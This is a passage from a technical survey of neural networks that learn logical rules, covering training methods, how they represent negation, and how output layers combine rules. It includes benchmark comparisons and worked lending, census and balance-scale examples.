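The straight-through estimator keeps the step in the forward pass, when the network computes its prediction, but substitutes a different derivative in the backward pass, when it computes the gradients. RNS uses the simplest substitute, 1. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.05, which the step converts to +1. If the gradient at the step's output is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, each update lowers the weight by 0.02, first to 0.03, then to 0.01, then to −0.01. The first two updates don't change the network's predictions, and the third removes the connection.

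DR-Net also uses a straight-through estimator, but it blocks the gradient whenever y is below 0, which Qiao and colleagues found improves results. A rule therefore learns only from rows where the weights of its failed conditions add up to no more than 1. In the example with 50 inputs, y is 1 − 25 × 0.5 = −11.5, so the gradient is exactly 0. With weights of 0.02, y would be 0.5 and the gradient would pass. Using a sum therefore does not prevent vanishing gradients if a neuron's weights are too large. Qiao and colleagues also report that DR-Net trains better when the AND and OR layers are trained alternately, possibly because each phase has a simpler goal.

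TT-Sparse has to choose k inputs for each neuron. Every candidate input has a score s, and the forward pass uses the k inputs with the highest scores. The backward pass replaces this hard selection with degrees of selection,

π = σ(s/τ + c),

where σ is the S-shaped function used for soft thresholds, τ is a temperature, and c is the number that makes the degrees add up to k. Suppose a neuron can use two of three inputs, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the degrees are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45. The third input plays no part in the prediction, but its score and its weight still receive gradients, so it can overtake the second. At a temperature of 0.1, the degrees are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.01, and the weight of the third input hardly changes.

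These separate scores appear to help. When Soegeng and colleagues instead kept the inputs with the largest weights after training, results were worse on all four datasets they tried. On diabetes data, the AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.716. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Their selection method also uses no random noise. One published alternative that does was about as fast but needed 73 times as much memory, and its gradients varied from run to run.

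### Soft training, grafting and annealing

Another approach is to train a soft model with ordinary gradients and discretise it at the end, but discretising can make a correct output wrong. Suppose an AND should be false for a row in which five of its inputs are false, each with a weight of 0.4. The soft AND outputs 0.6^5 = 0.08, which is close to the correct value of 0. If the hard model keeps only the inputs with weights above 0.5, it drops all five and outputs 1.

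Gradient grafting, which Wang and colleagues developed for RRL, prevents this by running both models during training. It measures the error at the output of the hard model and sends it back through the soft one:

gradient = (slope of the error at the hard output) × (slope of the soft output with respect to the weights)

With a squared error, soft training in the example starts from an error of 0.08 and grafting from an error of 1. Both multiply that error by the same derivative, −0.6^4 or about −0.13, so grafting raises the five weights about 13 times as fast. Once the hard AND is false, the row's error is zero and the weights stop moving. But all five weights rise together, so the rule may end up with five conditions where one would have been enough.

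Grafting needs a forward pass through two models for every update, and Wei and Zhu criticise it as inefficient.

Annealing gradually hardens the soft model, so that almost nothing is left to discretise at the end. NeuRules anneals its thresholds, its choice of conditions and the order of its rules. The drawback is that early choices become difficult to revise, because the gradients of most alternatives fade as the temperature falls.

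FLARE combines annealing with grafting. Its forward pass always uses the hard choice of conditions, while its backward pass blends in the alternatives, heavily at first and then less and less, so a rule can still switch to a column it does not use.

### Swapping training methods between networks

Each network comes with its own training method, so comparing finished systems cannot show which method is best. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez therefore trained five published learners with each other's methods and left everything else as published. The learners were RRL, DR-Net, NeuRules, RL-Net (which arranges DR-Net's AND neurons into a rule list) and GradTree (a decision tree trained by gradients). The table gives the average macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) on 42 datasets. Bold marks each learner's own method.

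| Learner | Straight-through | Straight-through, derivative 1 | Grafting | Soft, then discretised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 31.10 | 31.10 | **66.84** | 58.80 |
| RL-Net | **63.65** | 32.56 | 58.54 | 55.11 |
| DR-Net | **57.98** | 34.80 | 63.21 | 41.26 |
| GradTree | **60.71** | 61.54 | 59.59 | 57.07 |
| NeuRules | 59.55 | 52.62 | 62.90 | **63.96** |

The first column uses the derivative of each learner's own soft version of the step. The soft training of NeuRules includes its annealing.

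RRL depends heavily on grafting. Replacing it with soft training, the best substitute, lowers RRL's score by 8.04 points, and with a straight-through estimator RRL usually predicts the same class for every row. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain that RRL's AND and OR functions have no gradient once the weights are exactly 0 or 1. For example, if an AND computed as a plain product has weights of 1 on two false inputs, the derivative for each weight contains the other input's factor, which is 0. Grafting avoids this by taking the derivative at the soft weights.

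DR-Net is the only learner that gains consistently from a swap. Grafting raises its score by 5.23 points, and by 1.29 points on a second collection of 38 datasets. The reason may be that DR-Net blocks gradients when y is below 0, since a similar block lowered FLARE's score by about 4 points.

The results do not show that any one method is best. On both collections, RRL, RL-Net and NeuRules each do best with their own method, or not significantly worse than with the best one. This is partly to be expected, because their designers chose the other settings, such as learning rates and starting weights, to suit that method. Substitute methods might do better than they do in the table if these settings were retuned for them.

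Even with their best swap of training method, these learners all score more than 10 points below FLARE on the 42 datasets. The training method is not the main reason for that gap, much of which comes from how a system weights its rules.

Within FLARE, the choice of method matters less, with two exceptions. A single FLARE model scores 73.60 with grafting and nearly the same with the two unblocked versions of the straight-through estimator. The exceptions are soft training without annealing, which scores 65.17, and the straight-through estimator with blocked gradients, which scores 69.78. Both do worse than leaving the conditions random and training only the weights of the rules, which scores 71.24.

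The Gumbel-softmax estimator beats grafting in single FLARE models. It adds random noise to the candidates' scores, so training keeps testing alternatives for longer. On nine small datasets, training tested an average of 7.3 different conditions per rule, against 4.6 with grafting. In a model with 40 rules, the estimator raised the average score on the 42 datasets from 74.00 to 75.09. It made no significant difference to the full version of FLARE, which averages eight models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suggest that the eight models already explore different conditions between them.

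### Rules that stop learning

A rule can get stuck during training even when the training method suits the network. When a neuron multiplies the truth values of its conditions, the derivative for each condition is the product of all the others. If only one condition is false on a row, it still gets a gradient because the others are all true, but if two or more are false, every product includes a zero and the row contributes no gradient to the rule.

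This happens constantly with long rules. Suppose that each condition is true for half the rows, independently of the others. Training can use a row to improve a rule only if the row fails at most one of the rule's conditions. That includes half the rows for a rule with three conditions, about 1 per cent for a rule with ten, and about 2 rows in 100,000 for a rule with twenty.

A rule such as "job = clerk AND job = technician AND job = manager" can never hold, because nobody in the table has more than one job. At least two of its three conditions fail on every row, so the rule contributes nothing to the predictions and no row provides a gradient that could fix it.

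The usual solution is to restart dead rules. FLARE gives them new random conditions after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Perreault and colleagues also reset rules at every epoch.

FLARE also takes a precaution for categorical columns by treating a non-matching category as true to degree 0.1 instead of 0 in the backward pass. The forward pass, and therefore the deployed model, still uses 0.

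The formula for AND affects how often rules die. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried replacing FLARE's product with the Yager AND, a fuzzy-logic formula that earlier researchers had recommended. It becomes exactly 0 once the conditions are false enough, even if none is completely false, and its gradient is then 0 too. With the Yager AND, the number of rules that decided at least one row fell from 27.8 to 19.6, and most rules meant to combine two conditions ended up with only one.

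A reset only helps if random conditions have a fair chance of being true at the same time, which they often do on ordinary tables. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tested FLARE on networks of scientific papers, where the conditions concern thousands of rare words and a random combination of them almost never occurs. On one network with 11,109 variables, FLARE classified 41.8 per cent of the papers correctly when its conditions stayed random and 51.7 per cent when gradients could change them.

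## Representing NOT

The lending formula, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 AND x4, needs NOT as well as AND and OR. Networks represent NOT in several ways, and with some of these the negation never appears in the printed rules.

### The limit of AND and OR

A formula is monotone if switching an input from false to true can never switch the formula from true to false. Every formula made only of plain features, AND and OR is monotone, and the proof works upwards from the smallest parts:

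- A single feature is monotone because it equals its input.
- If an AND of monotone parts is true, all its parts are true. They stay true when an input switches to true, so the AND stays true.
- If an OR of monotone parts is true, at least one part is true. That part stays true, so the OR does too.

The lending formula is not monotone, because it accepts an applicant with a salary, proof of identity and no recent default but rejects the same applicant when x3 becomes true.

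Adding layers or data cannot help. Each of the three inputs that should be accepted is paired with one that differs only in x3 and should be rejected. A monotone formula that accepts the first input in a pair must also accept the second, so it gets at least one input in each pair wrong. It can be right on at most 13 of the 16 inputs, the same as always answering "no". Soft weights between 0 and 1 have the same limit, because the factor 1 − w(1 − x) never falls when x rises.

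Of the 65,536 possible functions of four true-or-false inputs, only 168 are monotone, meaning they can be written without NOT. That count includes "always true" and "always false". Some useful rules are monotone, such as the tic-tac-toe rule that X has won if X holds three squares in a line. A perfect score on that game therefore doesn't show whether a network can handle negation.

### Negated copies of the inputs

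The designs differ in how many weights they need and in what training must change to turn x into NOT x. In this table, n is the number of binarised features. Each count is the number of weights in one neuron that takes those features as input, excluding its bias and any weight that sets whether the neuron computes AND or OR.

| Design | Weights per neuron | Change from x to NOT x |
|---|---|---|
| Negated copies | 2n | One weight falls and another rises |
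| Signed weights | n | The weight passes through zero |
| Negation gates | 2n | The gate's weight changes sign |
| NAND neurons with signed weights | n | The weight passes through zero |

The simplest design keeps the neurons unchanged and adds an input 1 − x for every input x. The lending network then has eight inputs, and an AND neuron computes one of the two lending rules by selecting x1, x4 and 1 − x3.

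Adding a negated copy of each input doubles the parameters only in the weight matrix applied to the inputs. Pan, Wei and Zhu (2026), who learn rules for recommending films and businesses in *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations*, overstate the increase when they object that copies double the parameters in every later weight matrix. On one dataset of 3,706 films, their model does best with 2,000 rules. The rules have 7.4 million weights and the output layer has another 7.4 million. Negated copies would raise the total by half, from 14.8 to 22.2 million.

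Negated copies of the inputs give x and NOT x separate weights, so both can have partial weight during training. But both weights can also end up at 1. An AND that contains "x AND NOT x" is never true, and an OR that contains "x OR NOT x" is always true.

An AND that requires both a condition and its negation can never be true. With the weighted product, training can sometimes repair it, because exactly one of the two fails on each row, and that one gets a gradient whenever all the rule's other conditions hold.

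*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) introduces a model that trains on random formulas and then produces DNF rules for new tables without retraining. To prevent a rule from containing both x and NOT x, the model scores them as separate candidates for each rule and drops whichever scores lower. The additional candidates need few extra weights, because the model computes each score from statistics, such as how often the condition is true among positive rows. The check only catches exact opposites, so "age > 60 AND age < 36" would pass.

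### One signed weight per input

In DR-Net, a positive weight on an input x requires x, and a negative weight requires NOT x. Qiao and colleagues point out that this halves the number of inputs compared with methods that select from ready-made conditions. They encode a colour with three values and an age with three thresholds as six inputs, where those methods would need twelve. The reduction in trained parameters is smaller, because DR-Net also trains an on-off mask for every weight to help the weight reach exactly zero.

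Perreault and colleagues use weights from −1 to 1. Their full formula for an AND neuron is

AND = a × product of (1 − A⁺(1 − x))(1 − A⁻x).

Here A is the weight on input x. A⁺ equals A if A is positive and 0 otherwise, and A⁻ equals the absolute value of A if A is negative and 0 otherwise. The number a, between 0 and 1, accounts for information missing from the table. A weight of 1 reduces the two brackets to x, a weight of −1 reduces them to 1 − x, and a weight of 0 reduces them to 1, which leaves the input out.

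Suppose a is 1 and the weights on the four lending features are 1, 0, −0.7 and 1. An applicant with a salary, proof of identity and a recent default gets 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, because the network has only partly learned NOT x3.

The weight is the probability that the rule requires x minus the probability that it requires NOT x, and the model assumes that at least one of the two is zero. A weight of 0.2 therefore means a 20 per cent probability that the rule requires x, and cannot mean 50 per cent for x and 30 per cent for NOT x. Perreault and colleagues call this a cognitive bias, because the network must lower the probability for x to zero before it can raise the probability for NOT x.

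This restriction does little harm for a single condition. In both DR-Net and the product formula, only rows where x is false can change a positive weight, and only rows where x is true can change a negative one. Suppose a rule is "salary AND default" but should be "salary AND NOT default". The rule wrongly rejects applicants with a salary and no default, and training on them lowers the weight on "default" to zero. The rule is then just "salary", which wrongly accepts defaulters with a salary, and training on them lowers the weight below zero, with the error falling at every stage.

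Training can get stuck when two conditions have to flip together. Suppose an alarm should sound when two sensors are both on or both off. One rule is already "a AND b", and a second, identical rule should become "NOT a AND NOT b". Dropping a from the second rule leaves "b", which adds only false alarms, and dropping b does the same. When both sensors are off, both conditions in the second rule fail, so with the product formula and full weights there is no gradient. Negated copies would not help, because they get no gradient from this starting point either.

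Signed weights also need a convention for discretisation. In DR-Net even a tiny weight has full effect, so one small update across zero can reverse a condition unless the mask has switched it off. Pan and colleagues include an item only if its weight is above 0.5 or below −0.5. A weight must then change by a full unit to turn x into NOT x, and the item is left out of the rule in between, which makes the switch slower but less abrupt.

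Pan and colleagues take their soft AND and OR from a later version of RRL, described in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Those functions assume weights between 0 and 1, and the recommender paper does not explain how it applies them to negative weights.

A NOT can also be very broad in a recommender. In the film dataset with 3,706 titles, the average film has interactions from 4.5 per cent of users, so "NOT this film" is true for the other 95.5 per cent. One illustrative rule in the paper is "item 5 OR NOT item 12 OR item 23 OR item 47". If item 12 is an average film, nearly everyone satisfies this rule, and most of them may never have heard of the film. The paper includes no experiment without negation, and neither rule in its case study contains a NOT, so the value of negation for recommendations remains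 unknown.

### A gate on every connection

RNS uses separate weights to select an input and to set its sign. Each link from an input to the first logical layer has a connection weight and a second weight, the negation gate, which determines whether the input enters as x or NOT x. The input is +1 or −1, and the gate multiplies it by +1 to keep it or by −1 to negate it.

When a gate on each connection selects either x or NOT x, a neuron needs as many weights as it would with negated copies of the inputs, but it cannot contain "x AND NOT x". Training changes x to NOT x by moving the gate's weight past zero. This reverses the condition on every row at once, without a stage in which the rule ignores it.

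The gate on an unconnected input gets no gradient, because the derivatives that Wei and Zhu give for the minimum and maximum cover only connected inputs. If training later connects that input, it enters the rule with whatever sign the gate has at that point. The sign may be wrong, and training can correct it only afterward.

Wei and Zhu tested RNS without its negation gates. The F1 score fell from 98.37 to 97.68 on the activity data and from 77.18 to 76.92 on the bank data. Elsewhere in the paper, they report different scores for the full model on the same datasets without explaining why, and these differences are larger than the drops.

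These two datasets are also a poor test of negation. The activity data is all numerical, and RNS already gives each numerical column both lower and upper bounds. The bank data mixes numerical and categorical columns. The gates might matter much more in a harder test, one that used true-or-false features whose opposites are not among the inputs.

### Networks of NAND neurons

NAND is an AND followed by a NOT, so it is false only when all its inputs are true. Formulas made only of NANDs can express every true-or-false function. A NAND with the single input x gives NOT x, and a NAND of two NANDs gives an OR of ANDs:

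(a NAND b) NAND (c NAND d) = (a AND b) OR (c AND d).

Two layers of NAND neurons can therefore represent a DNF rule set with only one kind of neuron. But the NOTs in the two layers cancel, so the rules contain only features without negation.

Adding more layers does not fix this. If each layer takes input only from the layer before it, every path from an input to the output passes through the same number of NANDs. With an even number of layers, the network is monotone. With an odd number, switching an input to true can only switch the output from true to false. Neither kind of network can represent the lending formula, because a salary can turn a "no" into a "yes" and a default can turn a "yes" into a "no".

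A NAND network therefore needs either connections that skip a layer or signed weights. Negating the output of DR-Net's AND neuron gives a NAND neuron with n signed weights. This neuron learns NOT x the same way DR-Net does and has the same difficulties.

Signed weights are riskier in the output neuron, where they can negate a whole rule. Suppose a network has learned both lending rules, and the output weight for "x1 AND NOT x3 AND x4" becomes negative. The output is now true whenever that rule is false. By De Morgan's laws, this replaces the rule with three broad ones: "NOT x1", "x3" and "NOT x4". Together with the other lending rule, they accept 15 of the 16 possible inputs. The bank now rejects only applicants who have a salary, proof of identity, no default and no guarantor.

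DR-Net's OR neuron has only weights of 0 and 1, so it can include or drop a rule but never negate it, whereas Perreault and colleagues allow signed weights in every layer. Flipping the signs of an AND neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and replacing a with 1 − a, turns it into an OR neuron without changing the network's output, so two networks can compute the same function with their NOTs in different places.

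### Were earlier networks functionally complete?

A set of logical operators is functionally complete if formulas built from it can express every true-or-false function. Wei and Zhu, citing RRL and the network that preceded it, write that most existing work supports only AND and OR and is therefore incomplete. "Most" is debatable, since Pedrycz's neurons had a complement in the 1990s and DR-Net has signed weights. But the claim is correct for RRL's logical layers on plain true-or-false inputs, where the monotonicity proof applies.

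An explicit NOT is less necessary when the encoding supplies each feature's opposite, as RRL's lower and upper bounds nearly do for numerical columns. Wang and colleagues one-hot encode categorical columns, so a "recent default" column with the values "yes" and "no" becomes two features, and "default = no" is exactly the negation of "default = yes". When every feature has its opposite among the inputs, AND and OR are enough to express any function, because any function can be written in DNF, which places NOT only directly before a feature. Completeness can then depend on how the data is prepared, since some encoders drop one of the two columns as redundant.

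RRL's output layer provides another way around the limit. It adds up the rules with real-valued weights, and these can be negative. Give "(x1 OR x2) AND x4" a weight of +1 and "x3" a weight of −1, and accept an applicant whose score is above 0.1:

| (x1 OR x2) AND x4 | x3 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | reject |

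This is the lending formula, correct on all 16 inputs, and neither rule contains a NOT.

The same trick works for every true-or-false function. Write NOT x as 1 − x and multiply out, so that x1 AND NOT x3 AND x4 becomes

x1(1 − x3)x4 = x1x4 − x1x3x4.

The right-hand side is the rule "x1 AND x4" with a weight of +1 and the rule "x1 AND x3 AND x4" with a weight of −1. Any function can be written as such a weighted sum of plain ANDs, sometimes with a constant added. Multiplying out k negated conditions can produce 2^k terms, but a network with OR neurons often needs fewer. For example, "none of these ten conditions" needs only one OR with a negative weight.

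With enough rules, the whole RRL classifier can therefore express any function of its binarised features, even though its individual rules cannot. Wei and Zhu's claim holds only for individual rules. This also affects how to interpret their tests on known formulas. When the true rule was x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3, RRL learned "x1 AND x3" and "x2", which together would be exactly right if "x2" had a negative weight.

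### What hidden negation costs the reader

Suppose a loan officer receives the rules "(x1 OR x2) AND x4" and "x3", neither of which contains a NOT. An applicant with a salary, proof of identity and a recent default satisfies both rules, but the model rejects the application. Unless the officer also sees the signs of the weights, the recent default (x3) looks like a second reason to lend. In Wang and colleagues' case study on the bank data, a plot of RRL's output weights shows only their absolute values, so a reader cannot tell from it which rules count against a class.

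Printing the signs helps, but the officer still has to add up the weights to see whether a default blocks approval. Suppose the network splits the approval rule into "x1 AND x4" and "x2 AND x4", each with a weight of +1, and keeps −1 for "x3" (default). A defaulter with a salary, a guarantor and proof of identity now scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the model approves the loan. To block every defaulter, "x3" needs a weight of about −2. Whether "x3" acts as a NOT therefore depends on all the other weights, and adding another approval rule can let defaulters through even if the weight on "x3" stays the same.

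A rule can also count against a class when all the weights are positive. In Wei and Zhu's loan example, the rule that describes bad applicants has a weight of 0.3 for approval and 0.8 for rejection. The model picks the class with the higher score, so only the difference between the weights matters, which for approval is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A reader who checks only the approval weight would wrongly conclude that the rule counts in favor of approval.

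Rules become more confusing when they contain a visible NOT and also have a negative weight. In Pan and colleagues' recommender example, the rule "item 78 OR NOT item 56" lowers a film's score by 0.55. To find out which users avoid this deduction, a reader has to negate the rule with De Morgan's laws, which gives users who have interacted with item 56 but not item 78. One of RNS's rules for the bank data lowers the score for buying a deposit by 0.35, and part of it requires that the previous campaign was NOT a success. A past success therefore helps a customer's score by ruling out one of the ways the rule can apply.

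DR-Net's rule sets avoid these problems. Their output weights are only 0 or 1, so every negation appears as a literal inside a rule. People may still find a literal such as "NOT default" harder to process than one without NOT, but a clerk can check it against an application form without knowing the weights.

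## Combining rules into a prediction

After a network computes which rules hold for a row, its output layer turns those truth values into a class. DR-Net predicts "yes" if at least one rule holds, and the network of Perreault and colleagues uses a probabilistic version of the same idea. In the rule lists RL-Net and NeuRules, the first rule that holds determines the class. In RRL, RNS and FLARE, the rules add or subtract points for each class, and the network predicts the class with the most points.

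### One applicant, three output layers

All three output layers can express the lending formula, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 AND x4. An example applicant has a salary, proof of identity and a recent default, but no guarantor.

If satisfying any one rule is enough for approval, the model consists of the two DNF rules "salary AND NOT default AND identity" and "guarantor AND NOT default AND identity". The applicant has defaulted, so both rules fail and the bank rejects the application.

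As a rule list, the same policy reads:

1. If default, reject.
2. If salary AND identity, approve.
3. If guarantor AND identity, approve.
4. Otherwise, reject.

Rule 1 holds, so the clerk rejects the applicant without reading further.

In a points system, "salary AND identity" and "guarantor AND identity" add 1 point each, "default" subtracts 2, and the bank approves any score above 0.1. The applicant scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the bank rejects the application again.

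If the default disappears from the record, the first DNF rule holds, the rule list moves on to rule 2, and the score rises to 1, so all three models approve. If the default stays but the applicant finds a guarantor, all three still reject. Only with the score, which rises from −1 to 0, can the clerk see that the applicant is closer to approval.

| Output layer | To predict one case | To see what changing one condition does |
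|---|---|---|
| Any rule decides | For a "yes", find one rule that holds. For a "no", find a failed condition in every rule. | Recheck the rules that contain the condition. A "yes" stands as long as some rule still holds. |
| First rule decides | Go down the list to the first rule that holds. | Recheck the list down to the rule that decided. If that rule now fails, read on. |
| Points | Evaluate every rule and add up the points. | Recalculate every rule that contains the condition, then compare the change with the margin between the classes. |

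With a rule set like that of Qiao and colleagues, a "no" takes much longer to explain than a "yes", because the explanation must show why every rule failed to apply, not just name one that applied. If "yes" means approval, rejected applicants get the longer explanation, and they are the people most likely to ask for one.

DR-Net also needs an extra step to handle more than two classes. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one network per class, and when several networks or none gave a positive prediction, they chose the most frequent of the candidate classes. A rule list avoids such ties because only one rule determines the prediction for each row.

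### Adding up a real case

The points system takes more work with a learned model than with the three-rule bank. The 27-year-old in FLARE's census example is a woman with a master's degree who has never married and works 40 hours a week. Positive points count towards an income of at most $50,000:

| Rule | Points × truth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | −1.13 |
| Not living in a family | 1.79 × 1.00 | +1.79 |
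| Young | 1.13 × 0.92 | +1.04 |
| Young or younger AND never married AND working hours at most "fairly high" | 0.87 × 0.92 | +0.80 |
| Postgraduate education | −0.73 × 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Female | 0.33 × 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Working hours at most "low" | 1.16 × 0.19 | +0.22 |
| Young adult | 0.47 × 0.08 | +0.04 |
| The 28 other rules | | +0.49 |
| Total | | +2.85 |

The model predicts the lower income. None of the 28 other rules is more than 0.10 true, yet together they contribute more than the rule about her sex.

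If she marries and nothing else changes, she loses the 1.79 points for living outside a family and the 0.80 points from the rule about young people who have never married, and a rule for wives takes off another 0.64. Her score falls to −0.38, and the model now predicts the higher income. If she is white, a rule about educated, married white people lowers the score by another 0.77. To work this out, a reader has to find every rule that mentions the marital status or relationship column.

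In RNS, rules that fail also move the scores, because false is coded as −1. In the loan example of Wei and Zhu, the rule for good applicants holds and the rule for bad ones fails. The approval score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the rejection score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The scores differ by 1, and half of that difference comes from the rule that fails, which an explanation listing only the rules that hold would omit. If the applicant's debt ratio rose from 0.22 to 0.6, both rules would switch, and the scores would be −0.4 for approval and 0.6 for rejection.

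### Probabilities attached to rules

Perreault and colleagues account for missing information with two kinds of numbers, which they call biases. In the finished model, each rule has a bias a, the chance that its conclusion is true when its conditions hold. Each class has a bias o, the chance that a row belongs to the class when none of the class's rules holds.

Both can be estimated by counting training rows once the rules are final. If 100 past borrowers met a rule's conditions and 80 of them repaid, a is 0.8. If 200 borrowers met no rule and 20 of them repaid, o is 0.1. Where conditions are only partly true, each row counts in proportion to its degree of truth. The network then computes

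chance of the class = 1 − (1 − o) × product of (1 − a) over the rules that hold.

Suppose a second rule has a = 0.6. The chance of repayment is then 0.10 for an applicant who meets neither rule, 0.64 for one who meets only the second, 0.82 for one who meets only the first, and 0.93 for one who meets both.

When every a is 1 and every o is 0, the rules are combined with a plain OR. Otherwise, a rule can be true without determining the prediction. In two-class problems, Perreault and colleagues choose the cut-off that gives the best score. If the cut-off were 0.7, the second rule alone would not be enough for a "yes".

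Taking logarithms shows that this output layer is a restricted points system. Each rule that holds adds −ln(1 − a) points, or 1.61 for the first rule and 0.92 for the second. The starting score is 0.11, and a cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to 1.20 points. The points are never negative, so no rule can count against its own class.

An auditor can check these numbers by counting rows, which is an advantage over RRL's weights. A weight of 0.3 in RRL has no such meaning on its own, because training sets it jointly with all the other weights.

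The combined probability is less trustworthy. In the example, 80 per cent of the borrowers who met the first rule repaid, but the formula gives 82 per cent even to those who met no other rule, because it combines the 10 per cent background chance with a figure that already includes people who would have repaid anyway. Overlapping rules inflate the result further. If two rules cover nearly the same borrowers and each has an a of 0.8, the formula gives about 96 per cent. The method deletes a rule if another rule covers all the same cases, but partial overlaps remain. Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's independence assumption is false in most practical cases.

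### How much of the accuracy comes from the weights

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried to separate the value of the rules from the value of their weights. They ran four published learners on 42 datasets from the OpenML-CC18 collection, with five-fold cross-validation and three random seeds. They then kept each learner's rules but replaced its output layer with a logistic regression, a standard model that gives each rule a weight and adds the weights up. Finally, they fitted the same kind of regression to random rules of matching size. The scores are macro-F1:

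| Learner | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.00 | 71.34 | 66.26 |
| RL-Net | 63.53 | 66.64 | 52.49 |
| GradTree | 60.76 | 61.51 | 51.82 |
| DR-Net | 57.89 | 59.49 | 51.16 |

New weights raised every score, although the gain for DR-Net is not statistically significant. RRL gained the most even though it already used a weighted sum, so its improvement must come from fitting the weights better.

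The paper claims that random rules with learned weights beat every published gradient-trained rule learner it tested, and two sets of random rules do. The leaves of 30 random decision trees, which provide up to 960 rules, score 72.24. A FLARE model with 100 one-condition rules scores 71.26 when the rules stay random and training adjusts only the points. The best published learner, RRL, scores 69.99 even after tuning. The claim is not true of the matched random rules in the last column of the table, since each learner as published beats its own matched set.

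Enough random rules, or random rules built from FLARE's overlapping ranges, can beat the published learners. But a learner's own rules still beat random rules of the same size by 5 to 14 points when the weights are fitted in the same way.

The gains from new weights also call for some caution. The replacement regression counts rare classes more heavily, which macro-F1 rewards. It tunes one of its settings on the training data, whereas the published learners seem to have run with default settings in this part of the study. Tuning raises DR-Net from 57.89 to 66.08, much more than the 1.60 points from new weights.

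The evidence that weights matter most is stronger for FLARE itself. Random conditions score 71.26, and searching for better ones adds only 2.36 points. Listing every possible one-condition rule and learning only the weights scores 74.21, slightly better than searching. Adding 20 learned two-condition rules to that list raises the score by 0.28, which is indistinguishable from no effect. FLARE therefore gets most of its accuracy on these datasets without joining conditions with AND.

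The main benchmark uses the same 42 datasets, with tuned settings for every method:

| Model | How it reaches a prediction | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Sum over many decision trees | 78.78 |
| FLARE | Points | 77.67 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of the columns, no rules | 73.72 |
| RRL | Points | 69.99 |
| DR-Net | Any rule | 66.08 |
| RL-Net | First rule | 65.89 |
| NeuRules | First rule | 65.83 |

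The neural rule learners that add up points from their rules score higher than those that let one rule decide, but the output layer cannot explain the whole ranking. CLASSY, a rule list that uses no neural network, scores 68.59, close to RRL. FLARE also averages eight models, which added 2.42 points in an earlier version. Logistic regression, which uses no rules, beats every published neural rule learner in the table by at least 3.7 points.

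Points also let a model rank cases. On the 30 two-class tasks of a second collection, TabArena, RRL has an AUC of 0.767 and DR-Net 0.628. DR-Net scores lower partly because it outputs only a class, so its output can't be used to rank two "yes" cases by certainty.

### Where adding points wins

Perreault and colleagues compared their Neural Logic Network (NLN) with RRL and two other models on eight datasets. One is an optimal decision diagram, a kind of decision tree whose branches can rejoin. The other is XGBoost, which, like CatBoost, adds up many trees and is too large to read. The F1 scores were:

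| Dataset | NLN | RRL | Decision diagram | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 | 83.85 | 99.91 |
| Chess endgame | 99.31 | 99.47 | 97.89 | 99.34 |
| Monk2 (artificial puzzle) | 79.22 | 95.26 | 66.67 | 87.85 |
| Kidney disease | 98.08 | 98.91 | 97.67 | 99.03 |
| Wine | 94.44 | 95.58 | 95.87 | 98.22 |
| Adult (census income) | 65.38 | 80.31 | 60.45 | 70.47 |
| Balance scale, numerical | 57.54 | 73.86 | 53.86 | 66.86 |
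| Balance scale, categorical | 53.75 | 78.84 | 53.28 | 66.86 |

NLN and RRL score within about a point of each other on four datasets, and RRL leads by 15 to 25 points on the other four.

The gap between NLN and RRL on the census data may be partly an artefact of how F1 was calculated. Wang and colleagues report macro-F1 scores of 80.72 for RRL and 80.64 for XGBoost on the same dataset. In the newer comparison, RRL's score is almost unchanged, but XGBoost's is 10 points lower. This could happen if RRL's score averages the F1 of both classes and the other scores cover only the high earners, who are harder to predict. NLN would then be much closer to RRL than it appears in the table.

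The balance-scale data is the clearest example of why points help. Each row gives a weight and a distance for the left and right sides, all from 1 to 5, and the scale tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance. Perreault and colleagues say that their network could represent this only by encoding all 625 possible cases. That is an overestimate, because one rule can group several left weights that lead to the same result, so at most 125 rules per class are enough. Even so, people reading those rules would not recognise the law of the lever.

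A points system needs only 20 rules, each with a single condition, such as "left weight = 4". The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each rule about the left side adds the logarithm of its value to a total, and each rule about the right side subtracts it. With a weight of 4 at distance 3 on the left and 5 at distance 2 on the right, the total is ln 12 − ln 10 = 0.18, so the scale tips left. The model is correct on all 625 cases if the score for "left" is this total, the score for "right" is its negative, and the score for "balanced" is a constant 0.03. RRL's 78.84 is well short of that, so its training did not find this solution.

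### What the rules leave out

In the 20-rule model of the scale, the rules only list the values that each column can take. All the information about levers is in the points, so the rules alone don't explain the model's predictions. Learned models have the same problem to a lesser degree whenever much of their accuracy depends on the weights. On monk2, for example, RRL scores 95.26 without containing any of the 15 rules that define the puzzle.

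The output layer can greatly change what a rule means, as two models for kidney disease show. Perreault and colleagues merged their five cross-validated NLNs into one model, and did the same for RRL. After simplification, both merged models classify all 400 patients in the data correctly, and both contain the condition "diabetes = yes". In the NLN, this condition is a complete rule, so the model predicts kidney disease for any patient who meets it, whatever the other tests show. In the RRL model, it adds 0.31 to the score for disease, while a serum creatinine of at most 1.27 subtracts 1.00. A doctor reading only the condition could not tell whether it decides the prediction or just adds a little to a score.

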